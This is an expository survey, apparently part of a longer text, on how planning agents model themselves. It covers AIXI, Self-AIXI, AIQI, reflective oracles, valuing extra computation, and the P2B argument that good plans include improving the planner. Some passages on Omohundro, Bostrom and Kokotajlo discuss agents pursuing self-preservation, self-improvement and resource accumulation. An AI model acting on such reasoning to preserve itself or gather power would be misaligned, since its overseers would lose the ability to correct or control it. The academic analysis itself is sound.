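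Tree search is meant to avoid this waste, but it can end up comparing many versions of nearly the same plan. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) tested beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at every step, on general-knowledge questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, most of the lines of reasoning had a text similarity above 0.95. Monte Carlo tree search was also highly repetitive on school maths problems.

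Merging similar branches can cause the opposite problem. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila and Maurya (2026) tested a merging method on small Llama models with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. It found candidate solutions quickly but permanently discarded unexplored paths. Once it ran out of paths, a larger budget could not improve the result. They conclude that a search should adapt to its progress and remaining resources. Such adaptation is a form of metareasoning in the outside program.

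A better rule for allocating simulations may help. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) uses sequential halving, which divides the simulations equally among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. This suits a search in which only the final choice matters, as Hay and colleagues argued for game programs. The paper reports that with this method, accuracy on school maths problems rises with the number of simulations.

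The evaluator still matters in 2026. According to *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), deep search with light feedback works for models trained to follow instructions, because their attempts vary little. Broad sampling works better for models trained only to predict text, whose attempts vary more. Larger improvements from Monte Carlo tree search typically depend on trained process reward models.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that longer reasoning helps. It reconstructs search trees from the text that models write while playing a game. Models with larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at its high reasoning setting than at medium. Since the model was otherwise identical, the additional reasoning must have caused the improvement. But that reasoning may have included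 better evaluation of positions as well as more search, and the comparison does not show whether an outside search program would have used the same number of tokens better.

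## Planners whose predictive model includes themselves

A planner that looks ahead has to predict its own later choices as well as the world's responses. Most of the planners described so far make a fixed assumption about those choices. AIXI assumes it will always pick the best action, while MC-AIXI assumes in its rollouts that it will act at random. An agent with a self-model predicts its later behaviour instead and can correct these predictions from experience.

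### The anvil argument

AIXI's predictive model covers only the world outside the agent, so it leaves out the computer that chooses the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

The anvil argument is a long-standing objection to AIXI. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. AIXI can learn how anvils fall and what they crush, but it doesn't represent that computer as the source of its actions, so it may expect to keep acting after the computer is crushed. It might therefore drop the anvil for even a small reward.

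AIXI's defenders can reply that it only needs to predict what it would receive after the anvil falls. Some programs in its model return zero reward forever from that point, and others stop producing output. Suppose AIXI expects a future reward of 100 if it leaves the anvil alone, and 101 if it drops the anvil and nothing else changes. It will then drop the anvil only if the hypotheses that predict an end to all reward have a combined weight below about 1%. This reply assumes that rewards are positive. If AIXI expected negative rewards for the rest of its life, an end to all reward would look like an improvement.

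Those hypotheses can gain weight from smaller accidents, even though an agent that is still running has never observed its own destruction. If a falling brick breaks a camera and rewards drop, programs in which heavy objects break the robot's parts gain weight. A program that makes a special exception for the computer may be longer, and so start with less weight. AIXI could learn to avoid anvils this way, but nothing guarantees that it will learn in time.

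Wyeth gives a similar reply to the Heating Up game, a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box open and take all ten, but only after an enormous calculation. The box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI could never recognize that thinking for longer might heat it up. Wyeth answers that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn how they affect the box, as it learns the effects of any other action.

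Damage that changes the agent's choices without stopping it is a stronger objection to AIXI than the anvil, because the agent doesn't learn from experience to avoid it. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to "just behave properly".

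Wyeth and Hutter designed a variant, hardened AIXI, to deal with this case. At every step it recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step, and it treats any difference between those choices and its actual actions as an effect of the environment. A real robot could record its intended moves and compare them with its actual ones, but radiation might alter the record too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring showing that an agent cannot always tell whether its environment has changed its memory. Hibbard suggests a small secure memory that stores codes for detecting changes to the rest of the agent's memory.

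### Misjudging one's own later choices

A planner can misjudge its later behaviour even if nothing damages it. Suppose it can take a safe path worth 5, or a bridge worth 10 if it makes five correct moves in a row and 0 otherwise. It has a one in five chance of erring on each move, perhaps because it has too little time to search at each step. Its chance of crossing is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the bridge has an expected value of only 3.3.

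If the planner assumes that it will make no later mistakes, it values the bridge at 10 and chooses it, though the bridge yields on average 1.7 less than the alternative, which is worth 5. If it allows for a mistake only on the next move, it values the bridge at 8 and still chooses it. The bridge is the better choice only if the planner gets at least 87% of its moves right.

Random rollouts cause the opposite error. If there are two moves at each step, a random sequence crosses the bridge one time in 32, which gives an estimate of about 0.3. A planner that relied on this estimate would refuse the bridge even if it never made a mistake. With more simulations, MC-AIXI's estimates approach the value of perfect play, which is too high for a planner that will make mistakes.

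A model of the outside world can account for some of a planner's mistakes, such as when it picks the right move for crossing a bridge but slips on a wet plank. But if the planner picks the wrong move because it stopped searching too early, even a perfect model of the bridge won't predict the mistake. To predict such mistakes, the planner needs information about its own choices, which could be as simple as a count of how often they turn out to be right.

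### How Self-AIXI predicts and improves its actions

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to predict its own actions. They wanted a theory of systems such as AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, which train a policy to predict the moves that their searches will select. Self-AIXI works as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments and updates the weights after every percept, as AIXI does.
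2. It also keeps a weighted mixture of policies that might describe its own behaviour, and updates these weights after each of its actions.
3. For each action it could take now, it predicts the total reward if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction, and this choice becomes new evidence for the self-model.

In symbols, after history $h$ the agent chooses

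$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action $a$ in environment $\nu$ and then following policy $\pi$. The policies have weights $\omega$ and the environments have weights $w$. This rule maximises only over the present action, whereas AIXI's rule has a $\max$ for every future step.

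The agent improves because its choice is at least as good as what its self-model predicts. Suppose the self-model gives equal probability to two actions, one worth 4 and the other 6. Following the prediction would yield 5 on average, but Self-AIXI takes the action worth 6. The self-model then gives that action a higher probability in similar situations, which raises the estimated value of earlier actions that lead to those situations. Improvements therefore spread back to earlier choices, although the agent never optimises more than one step.

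Self-AIXI's decision about whether to cross the bridge depends on its past behaviour. If 40 of its 50 moves so far were correct and its self-model predicts the same rate on the bridge, the agent takes the safe path. After another 28 correct moves elsewhere, the rate is 68 in 78, the bridge is worth just over 5, and the agent crosses.

Catt and colleagues prove that, as Self-AIXI gains experience, the difference between the reward it can expect and the reward AIXI could expect from the same situation goes to zero on average. The proof assumes that the set of policies in the self-model includes Self-AIXI's own policy, but the paper gives no example of such a set. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its later mistakes must not reduce its reward much more after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes. If the discount factor is 0.99, the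 reduction can be at most about 1% larger.

Catt and colleagues think that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it can fail. An agent wants to reach another island, and its best plan is to jump in and swim, which it could easily do. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink. If the agent is Self-AIXI, it may never have been in the water, so its self-model may assign some probability to choosing to sink. If that makes jumping look too dangerous, the agent stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

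AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its own plan. The cleaning robot goes back into the radiation because it makes the same assumption. Wyeth concludes that trade-offs seem unavoidable, since an agent that can learn to distrust itself may also distrust itself without good reason.

Kim and Lee later removed the second assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability $\tau$. Its expected reward then comes within a chosen margin of the best possible from the situations it reaches, although a random action may already have caused irreversible harm, such as drowning it. The guarantee may also take extremely long to take effect. To bound the prediction error on unfamiliar action sequences, the proof multiplies the error on familiar histories by the number of available actions divided by $\tau$, once per step. With four actions and $\tau$ = 1%, that is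 a factor of 400 per step, or about $10^{13}$ over five steps.

### A small test of self-prediction

Catt and colleagues also tested self-prediction in MC-AIXI. In one version, rollouts used random actions, as in the 2011 version. In the other, context trees learned to predict the agent's own choices, and rollouts followed those predictions. Each version ran once on each of five tasks, for 10,000 moves with 500 simulations per move.

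| Task | Final average reward, random rollouts | Final average reward, self-predicted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

There was no significant difference on either Kuhn poker or biased rock-paper-scissors. MC-AIXI had solved all five tasks in 2011 with more experience and search, so self-prediction mainly helped the agent solve tasks sooner.

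The test is small, and it gave the two versions equal numbers of simulations, not equal computing time, even though predicting an action takes longer than picking one at random. It isn't a full test of Self-AIXI, because both versions still used tree search. The self-model served as a learned policy, much like the second predictor that Veness and colleagues tried in 2011. Better rollouts can explain the improvement even if the agent gained nothing from foreseeing its own mistakes.

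### AIQI and predicted returns

Self-AIXI predicts its environment and its own behaviour separately, then combines the two predictions to estimate future reward. AIQI, the idealised agent that Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW program approximates, instead learns to predict future reward directly. Its name stands for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

AIQI estimates the return that each available action would bring. A return is the discounted total of the rewards over a fixed number of steps, rounded to one of a limited set of values. The agent adds past returns to its history and makes its estimates with a weighted mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it acts at random.

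A return covering the next ten steps is known only after those steps are over. The agent therefore adds returns to its history at regular intervals at least as long as the return's horizon, rather than after every action. It keeps several of these histories, each with a different starting point, so that one is ready whenever it has to act.

In the bridge example, AIQI would take the safe path because its past crossings brought an average return of 3.3. Its mistakes have already lowered that average, so it doesn't need to predict them separately. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate also reflects the program's mistakes, because it is trained on the program's own results. A planner can therefore allow for its weaknesses without representing them as its own.

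If AIQI's predictors include the true pattern of returns under its own policy, its designers can choose settings that eventually keep its expected reward within any margin they like of the best possible from its current situation. AIXI has no such guarantee. According to a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, no deterministic agent can meet this standard for margins below a quarter of the maximum reward. AIQI avoids this limit because it explores at random.

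The disadvantage is that returns depend on both the world and whoever was acting. If AIQI learned from a history in which a clumsier agent kept falling off the bridge, it might avoid the bridge even though it could cross safely. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's experience even when some policy succeeds. AIXI, which models the environment separately, succeeds whenever any policy can.

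### A model that contains itself

Self-AIXI and AIQI both need a grain of truth, meaning the agent's initial beliefs must give some weight to what is true. This is hard to arrange when the truth includes the agent, because an agent that averages over a set of policies tends to be more complicated than any policy in the set, and so tends not to be in the set itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is also one of them. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the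 other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

A program can store a complete model of itself, because it can contain a description of its own code. Running that model is harder. If the program predicts its next action by simulating itself, the simulated copy has to simulate itself too, and the process never ends. Even a predictor that avoided this regress could face a contradiction. If a program queries the predictor about whether its own next output is more likely to be 0 or 1, then outputs whichever one wasn't predicted, either prediction will be wrong.

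A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. It is an imaginary device that takes a question about a program, an input and a number $p$: does the program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$? The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle has to follow two rules:

- If the probability of a 1 is greater than $p$, it answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than $1-p$, it answers no.

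In the remaining cases, such as when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, it may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose the contrary program asks about itself with $p$ = 1/2, outputs 0 after a yes and outputs 1 after a no. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 0 with probability 70%. The rules would then require the oracle always to answer no, contradicting the assumption that it answers yes 70% of the time. The only consistent oracle answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the rules allow a random answer.

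An agent can use a reflective oracle to compare its actions, choosing at random between equally good ones. Leike and colleagues proved that the set of policies computable with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable policy. This set also includes policies that are optimal under a wide range of beliefs about the set itself, so an agent can reason about a set of policies that includes its own.

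No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that one is limit-computable. Their procedure answers a growing list of questions with increasing precision, running the programs for longer each time and checking that the answers are consistent. A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle because its random answers hide the information needed to tell whether a program will stop.

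### Reflective AIXI and embedded agents

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, joint AIXI, without a reflective oracle. They considered an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some carefully chosen sequences of actions, the predictor never fully learns even this rule. After an adjustment that makes its probabilities sum to 1, the predictor does learn environments without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that prevent full learning.

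Reflective AIXI, first described in 2015, avoids this difficulty because its hypotheses, like the agent itself, may use a reflective oracle. A program can approximate it in the limit, which is a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI without a margin of error. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment, but they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

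*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects the 2016 work. Its agents can learn to predict one another. In repeated games with known rules, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Agents that explore by Thompson sampling reach the same result when the rules are unknown. The paper also constructs a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, the example missing from the Self-AIXI paper. All these results are limit-computable.

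Wyeth combined these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts jointly, and it optimises only its present action. Because it predicts its own actions, the cleaning robot could then learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but he later marked the theorem as broken. He had overlooked that the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take, which is also why Self-AIXI may stay on the shore.

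*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to agents that consider whole universes, each containing the agent's own policy and everything it interacts with. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. AIXI would not reason this way, because it treats its actions as independent of the environment.

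The paper proves that, under the grain-of-truth condition, such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each one's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. It uses reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and contains every computable universe. Agents may cooperate more as a result, but the proof doesn't reduce the computation they need.

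Reflective oracles therefore solve only part of a real planner's problem. They show that an agent can have consistent beliefs about itself. But they immediately answer questions that a real machine would need time to work out, so an agent with such an oracle never has to predict that it will run out of time on the bridge.

### Valuing additional computing power

A real planner should be able to work out whether more memory or a faster processor is worth having. Hibbard explains that ordinary planning cannot do this because, to calculate exactly what it would do with a larger search, the planner would have to run that search now, and it lacks the resources. By contrast, Hibbard proves that an agent outside its environment never changes its policy if it can compute its choice rule exactly and changes the policy only for a strict improvement.

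His solution is to learn from the past. After each past action, the agent calculates how well things have gone since. Leaving out the parts of his formula that concern human values, the value of step $i$ as seen from the present step $t$ is

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

where $u_j$ is the utility at step $j$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The division makes short and long records comparable. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and a utility of 1 at each of the last three steps, the sum is 2.71 and the denominator is 0.271. The value is therefore 10, the same as for a utility of 1 at every step forever.

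The agent then learns to predict these values from its actions, with observations as extra information, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If values averaged 12 after it added memory and 10 after other actions, it can learn that adding memory is useful without working out how it would use the extra memory. Hibbard argues that this is not circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of the world and of itself.

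Such predictions are possible in chess. Hibbard cites a 2013 study by Ferreira that found an approximate relation between a chess program's search depth and its Elo rating. A designer can use this relation to predict how strong a program that searches deeper will be before building it, without knowing which moves it will choose.

The method needs enough examples to learn from. An agent that has never changed its hardware has to extrapolate from other evidence, such as how its results vary with the time it spends searching. An agent that added memory just as its tasks became easier may mistake coincidence for cause and credit the memory with too much of the improvement.

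The framework can also handle an opponent that predicts the agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. An agent whose opponent can predict every move always loses, but an agent that chooses at random wins half the time. Hibbard therefore adds "choose at random" as an action with its own learned value. The agent can then discover that random choice works, without needing a detailed model of how the opponent predicts its moves.

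### How detailed a self-model must be

A useful self-model can be very simple. On the bridge, the model only has to include whether the planner gets more or less than 87% of its moves right. Such a model doesn't have to contain itself, because an error rate describes the planner without reproducing its calculations.

A more detailed self-model helps if the planner's reliability varies. Suppose half of all bridges are straight and half are crooked, and the planner makes no mistakes on straight bridges but errs on 40% of its moves on crooked ones. Its average error rate is still one in five, but a straight bridge is worth 10 to it and a crooked one only about 0.8. The table shows how the planner would do with different kinds of self-knowledge.

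| What the planner assumes about itself | What it chooses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| It never makes mistakes | Every bridge | 5.4 |
| It errs on one move in five everywhere | Always the safe path | 5.0 |
| It errs only on crooked bridges | Straight bridges, otherwise the safe path | 7.5 |

The planner with a crude self-model does worse here than the one that wrongly believes it is perfect. An agent like AIQI that recorded the results of whole crossings would also do better than the planner with the crude self-model, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds of bridge apart, because it would value the average bridge at 5.4 and cross. Predicting overall results can be safer than combining many small predictions about oneself, because the mistakes may not be independent.

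A more detailed self-model also takes more data and computation to learn. If the planner kept separate error rates for 100 kinds of bridge, it would need to cross each kind many times before those rates were reliable. The extra detail is worth having only if it changes enough decisions to justify the extra learning.

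## Planning to become a better planner

A planner that can predict how it would do with more data, more memory or a better search can plan to get them. In *P₂B*, Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021) argue that most good plans include steps like these. The title is a recursive abbreviation of "Plan to P₂B Better" and refers to a feedback loop in which a better planner is also better at planning its next improvement.

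### How planning can correct itself

Kumar and Kokotajlo use "planning" broadly. It covers any process that predicts the results of possible actions and takes those with good predicted results, as well as any collection of rules of thumb that behaves in much the same way. It also includes carrying out the plan. Their argument has three premises:

1. Planning often fails for reasons that something could be done about. The predictive model may be inaccurate or unwieldy, the planner may have too few actions to choose from, or it may waste time predicting and judging results.
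2. A planner can often do something about them, because its actions can nearly always affect at least one planner, namely itself. It can gather data, switch to a faster algorithm or move to a place where it has more options.
3. If no obvious action reaches the goal, the planner has to leave the problem to someone else, usually its own future self. It should therefore try to leave that future self closer to the goal, or able to approach it faster.

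They conclude that most good plans, for almost any goal, include steps towards better planning. In one of their examples, a person walking to a door looks up from a phone and sees where the handle is, so a moment later they can better plan how to grasp it.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had each earlier listed things that would be useful to an agent whatever its goal, such as staying in existence, improving itself, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged. Kumar and Kokotajlo treat all of these as ways to get more or better planning towards the agent's goal. For example, an agent that stays in existence keeps one planner working towards its goal, and an agent with more resources has better actions to choose from.

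The second premise is easiest to accept for small corrections. In the Tiger task, MC-AIXI listens at the doors to inform its next choice, which counts as planning to plan better even though MC-AIXI has no self-model. Replacing a slow search algorithm also counts, but an agent can plan to do that only if its model includes the algorithm. Kumar and Kokotajlo acknowledge that a planner won't correct itself if it can't recognise the importance of better planning. A planner whose main fault is weak search also has to use that search to find the remedy.

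### When an upgrade pays

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the improvement. An agent has 100 steps and earns 1 unit per step. It can stop earning for 10 steps to make an upgrade that doubles its rate, and it can do this repeatedly. If it makes $k$ upgrades first and then works until the end, it earns

$$(100 - 10k) \cdot 2^k$$

The table compares this with an upgrade that takes just as long but raises the rate by only 10%.

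| Upgrades before starting work | Steps left for work | Total if each upgrade doubles the rate | Total if each upgrade adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 180 | 99 |
| 2 | 80 | 320 | 97 |
| 4 | 60 | 960 | 88 |
| 8 | 20 | 5,120 | 43 |
| 9 | 10 | 5,120 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With doubling, the best plan spends 80 or 90 of the 100 steps on upgrades, but if each upgrade gains only 10%, making even one is worse than making none.

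In general, suppose the agent has $T$ steps left, and an upgrade takes $c$ steps and multiplies the rate by $g$. The upgrade pays if $(T - c)\,g > T$, which means

$$T > \frac{c\,g}{g - 1}$$

The doubling raises the agent's total output only if more than 20 steps remain, and the 10% gain only if more than 110 remain. The smaller upgrade can still be very valuable in a longer life. With 1,000 steps, an agent that makes 89 of these upgrades and then works for the remaining 110 steps earns about 530,000 units, compared with 1,000 if it makes no upgrades.

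These large totals depend on every upgrade being as good as the last. Suppose instead that the first upgrade adds 100% to the rate, the next 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. The best plan for 100 steps is then to make three upgrades, which gives a total of 262.5, well above 100 but far below 5,120.

An upgrade can also fail. If a failed attempt at doubling only wastes the ten steps, the first attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in nine. If failure leaves the agent unable to earn anything, the chance has to be above five in nine. An agent that changes its own program may risk this second kind of failure.

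### What a short search misses

The agent in the model can find the upgrade by ordinary plan search, but only if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose it looks 15 steps ahead and replans after every step. Working earns 15 units in that time, whereas upgrading leaves five steps at double the rate, for a total of 10. The agent therefore works, makes the same choice at every later step, and ends its life with 100 units. If it looks 20 steps ahead, both choices give 20. If it looks 21 steps ahead, upgrading gives 22 and working gives 21, so it upgrades. It keeps upgrading until only 20 steps are left, and ends with 5,120 units.

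One more step of lookahead can therefore make a fiftyfold difference, but an exhaustive search with four actions per step would take almost 13 days to look 20 steps ahead. Sampling may not help either, because if the upgrade requires ten particular actions in a row, a random rollout will complete it about once in a million attempts.

Learned shortcuts can make the upgrade much easier to find. If the agent treats the whole upgrade as one multi-step action, it has only a few plans to compare. If it estimates value by multiplying the current rate by the number of steps left, it only has to look ten steps ahead, because it will value the situation after the upgrade at 90 × 2 = 180. Hibbard's agent, which learns how well things went after it added memory, would not have to search for the upgrade.

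Without such guidance, a weak planner can miss the improvements it needs most, and the second premise of the argument does not hold for it.

### Choosing data and computations

Kokotajlo said his biggest influence was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2016 and later revised. A tool AI, in Holden Karnofsky's sense, calculates the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent AI carries out the action itself. Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at learning and prediction as well as at acting.

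One argument for this is that an agent can imitate a tool by only communicating, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. These conditions are hard for a weak planner to meet. In the upgrade model, an agent that looks 15 steps ahead gains nothing from having the upgrade available. Extra options can even make an agent perform worse, as they do in MC-AIXI's search.

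Gwern's other argument is that choices can improve a neural network at many levels:

- during a computation, which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to continue;
- during training, which examples to use and how much to change the network after each batch;
- when collecting data, which new examples to ask for;
- when designing the network, which structure and settings to use;
- in the outside world, which actions or experiments to try.

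Choosing data well can greatly reduce how much a program needs. Suppose a program has to find a boundary on a line from 0 to 1, and can test which side of the boundary any point is on. If it always tests the middle of the remaining interval, ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles that reports theoretical results showing this kind of advantage for a simple problem. The gains are smaller in ordinary experiments, although choosing measurements well can still improve precision by 50% or more over dividing them equally.

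A passive learner may never get the data it needs. Gwern gives the example of random robot arm movements, which would probably include no successful grips. An agent can repeat its best attempt with small changes and learn from the results. Gwern also points to the original AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Chai and Railton (2026) similarly argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that every action is also an experiment, because an agent acts on expectations and the result can prove its model wrong. They list seven basic capacities of agents, including planning, self-monitoring and learning from unexpected results, and place self-reflection among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. On their account, an agent can therefore start learning through action before it reflects on itself.

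Gwern also lists drawbacks. Systems with more choices are harder to build, can take much more computation to train, and use up data in learning how to choose. Another objection is that large networks learn mostly by predicting fixed data, without choosing any actions. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer shows how far this can go, although its training data came from Stockfish's searches.

The examples show that choosing computations and data often helps, but few of them involve planning. A network that concentrates on part of an image follows a learned rule, and a system that asks about the middle of an interval applies a fixed formula. Neither has to predict how its choice will affect its later reasoning.

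*Tools want to become agents* comes closer to planned self-improvement. It considers a tool that has to find the best plan for a goal, using whatever resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to improve the tool and then use it. The argument assumes that the tool's model includes the tool and that its search covers such plans, which isn't true of a route planner that considers only roads.

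### Six levels of algorithms

*P₂B* belongs to a series, Kokotajlo's *Agency* (2021). In a post added to it in May 2022, Kokotajlo sorted algorithms into six levels:

1. Respond in ways that worked for one's ancestors, such as swimming towards warmth.
2. Do what has worked in one's own past.
3. Imitate others who succeeded in similar situations.
4. Imagine the results of various plans and choose the one that turns out best. This is plan search.
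5. Learn from experience how to think, including how many actions to consider, how long to imagine their results and when to rely on habit.
6. Apply imitation and planning to one's own thinking, by using methods that worked for others or that one predicts will work better.

He conjectured that higher levels require more computation but are more powerful and general when done well. He also expected real agents to switch between levels, for example by planning the first few times they brush their teeth and then doing it by habit.

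MC-AIXI is at the fourth level, because its designers set the horizon and the number of simulations. The language models that Paglieri and colleagues trained to decide when to plan partly reach the fifth. Only the sixth level includes plan search over the planner's own thinking, and it uses the same method as the fourth. The ranking therefore fits the view that reflection can follow from planning once the predictive model is broad enough. But it places learned control of thinking before reflection, and this control could be what makes the planner fast enough to reason about itself.

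A reader objected that the sixth level combines two different abilities. People learn ways of thinking from others all the time, for instance at school, but improving one's thinking purely by imagining how a new method would work seems much harder. Kokotajlo agreed that the level should be split. A weak planner can get around the lookahead problem by imitating others, because it can copy an upgrade that it could not have found by search.

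### Objections to the argument

Several objections appear in *P₂B* itself or in the discussion below it. One is that the thesis is trivial. If "planner" covers anything that acts as if it planned, and "better" covers having more money or a better location, then almost any useful preparation is a step towards better planning. Kumar and Kokotajlo accept this. They say they are offering a useful way of looking at agents that they want to build on, and that the thesis is not important by itself.

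This reply saves the thesis, but we can then predict little from it. A narrower version, that most good plans include improvements to the planner's own reasoning, isn't trivial, because it can be false. It is false for the agent with 100 steps when the upgrade is 10%, but true when the upgrade is a doubling.

Another objection is that an agent could look up its actions in a fixed table that lists the best action for every situation. This agent does no planning, so it can't improve its planning. But the best actions for many goals include staying alive and gaining power, so the table would still contain them, and these aims therefore can't all be forms of better planning. Another commenter replied that, by the post's definition, a table that acts like a planner is a planner, and that it improves its planning whenever it takes actions that help it reach its goal later.

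The reply depends on the same broad definition of planning that made the thesis look trivial. If planning means only predicting and comparing results, the objection succeeds, because an agent can seek resources without improving its reasoning. But the objection has limited relevance to real machines. If each step brings one of two observations, a table for 100 steps needs about $10^{30}$ entries, and something has to work out what to put in them.

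A planner that only ever improves itself achieves nothing, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. In the upgrade model, ten upgrades leave no time for work. Kumar and Kokotajlo reply that better planning is only the most widely useful means to a goal, and that a planner should act directly on its goal whenever it sees an obvious way to achieve it. They think realistic planners can keep looking for these opportunities while they improve.

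How well this works depends on the planner's horizon. Suppose the agent that looks 21 steps ahead runs forever. After each upgrade, it again predicts 22 units from upgrading once more for every 21 from working immediately, so it always plans to start work after the next upgrade and never does. A deadline or diminishing returns would prevent this. If the second upgrade adds only 50%, the agent makes one upgrade and then works.

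Kumar and Kokotajlo see a more practical danger in habits. An agent that uses rules of thumb to save computation may come to pursue money or power for their own sake because they were so often useful.

The remaining objection is that resources may be as fundamental as planning. The post describes gathering resources as a way to plan better, but a commenter pointed out that better planning could equally be described as a way to use more resources. The upgrade model doesn't distinguish these descriptions, because a second machine and a better algorithm both double the rate. The difference matters if the agent needs both planning skill and equipment, and its rate depends on whichever is scarcer. An agent that improves only its planning then gains nothing once equipment is the bottleneck.

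### Agents as accumulators of resources

Kokotajlo later moved towards the resource view. In *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) describes agents as feedback loops that use data, money, political power and other widely useful resources to get more of them. He compares them to chain reactions that spread by consuming fuel. Fire is the most familiar of these reactions, but there are others, and similarly some resource loops have no planner. A system can also gather resources by imitating successful agents, as long as it has good examples to copy. He expects planners to direct the largest loops, because planners can also succeed where there is nothing to imitate.

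He also compares an agent with a difficult goal to a car. A conveyor belt is built for one route, but a car can carry a load to almost any destination, and the load matters only at the beginning and end of the trip. Similarly, the agent can mostly ignore its goal while it gathers resources, then use them to pursue the goal.

If resources grow in proportion to what an agent already has, a small difference in skill can become a large difference in resources. An agent whose resources grow by 12% per round will have about six times as much after 100 rounds as one that starts with the same amount and grows by 10%. After 300 rounds, it will have more than 200 times as much. This growth can continue only while there are resources left to gather. Kokotajlo recognises this limit in his fire analogy, where a better kind of fire may start too late or be surrounded by fuel that has already burnt.

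He calls the thesis an empirical claim about our world that could have been false, and admits that he has no proof or decisive study. He supports it mainly with analogies.

A related account interprets Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism in the same way, describing an agent as a set of reflexes that together bring in resources, plus a place to store those resources. The reflexes have to work together, since an animal that puts food in its mouth but always spits it out will starve. Animals whose reflexes fit together waste less energy, so evolution favours them, and some of their descendants may eventually notice this and try to become more effective on purpose.

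Critics doubted that gathering power, choosing actions by their predicted results, and being competent in many areas go together as closely as this suggests. A government office may serve the public badly and still defend its own position well. Leading politicians have great power, but they don't seem unusually devoted to improving their own thinking. The account's defender conceded that politicians are evidence against it, but suggested that politics might be a special case because politicians benefit from hiding their motives. He thought business leaders fit the account better.

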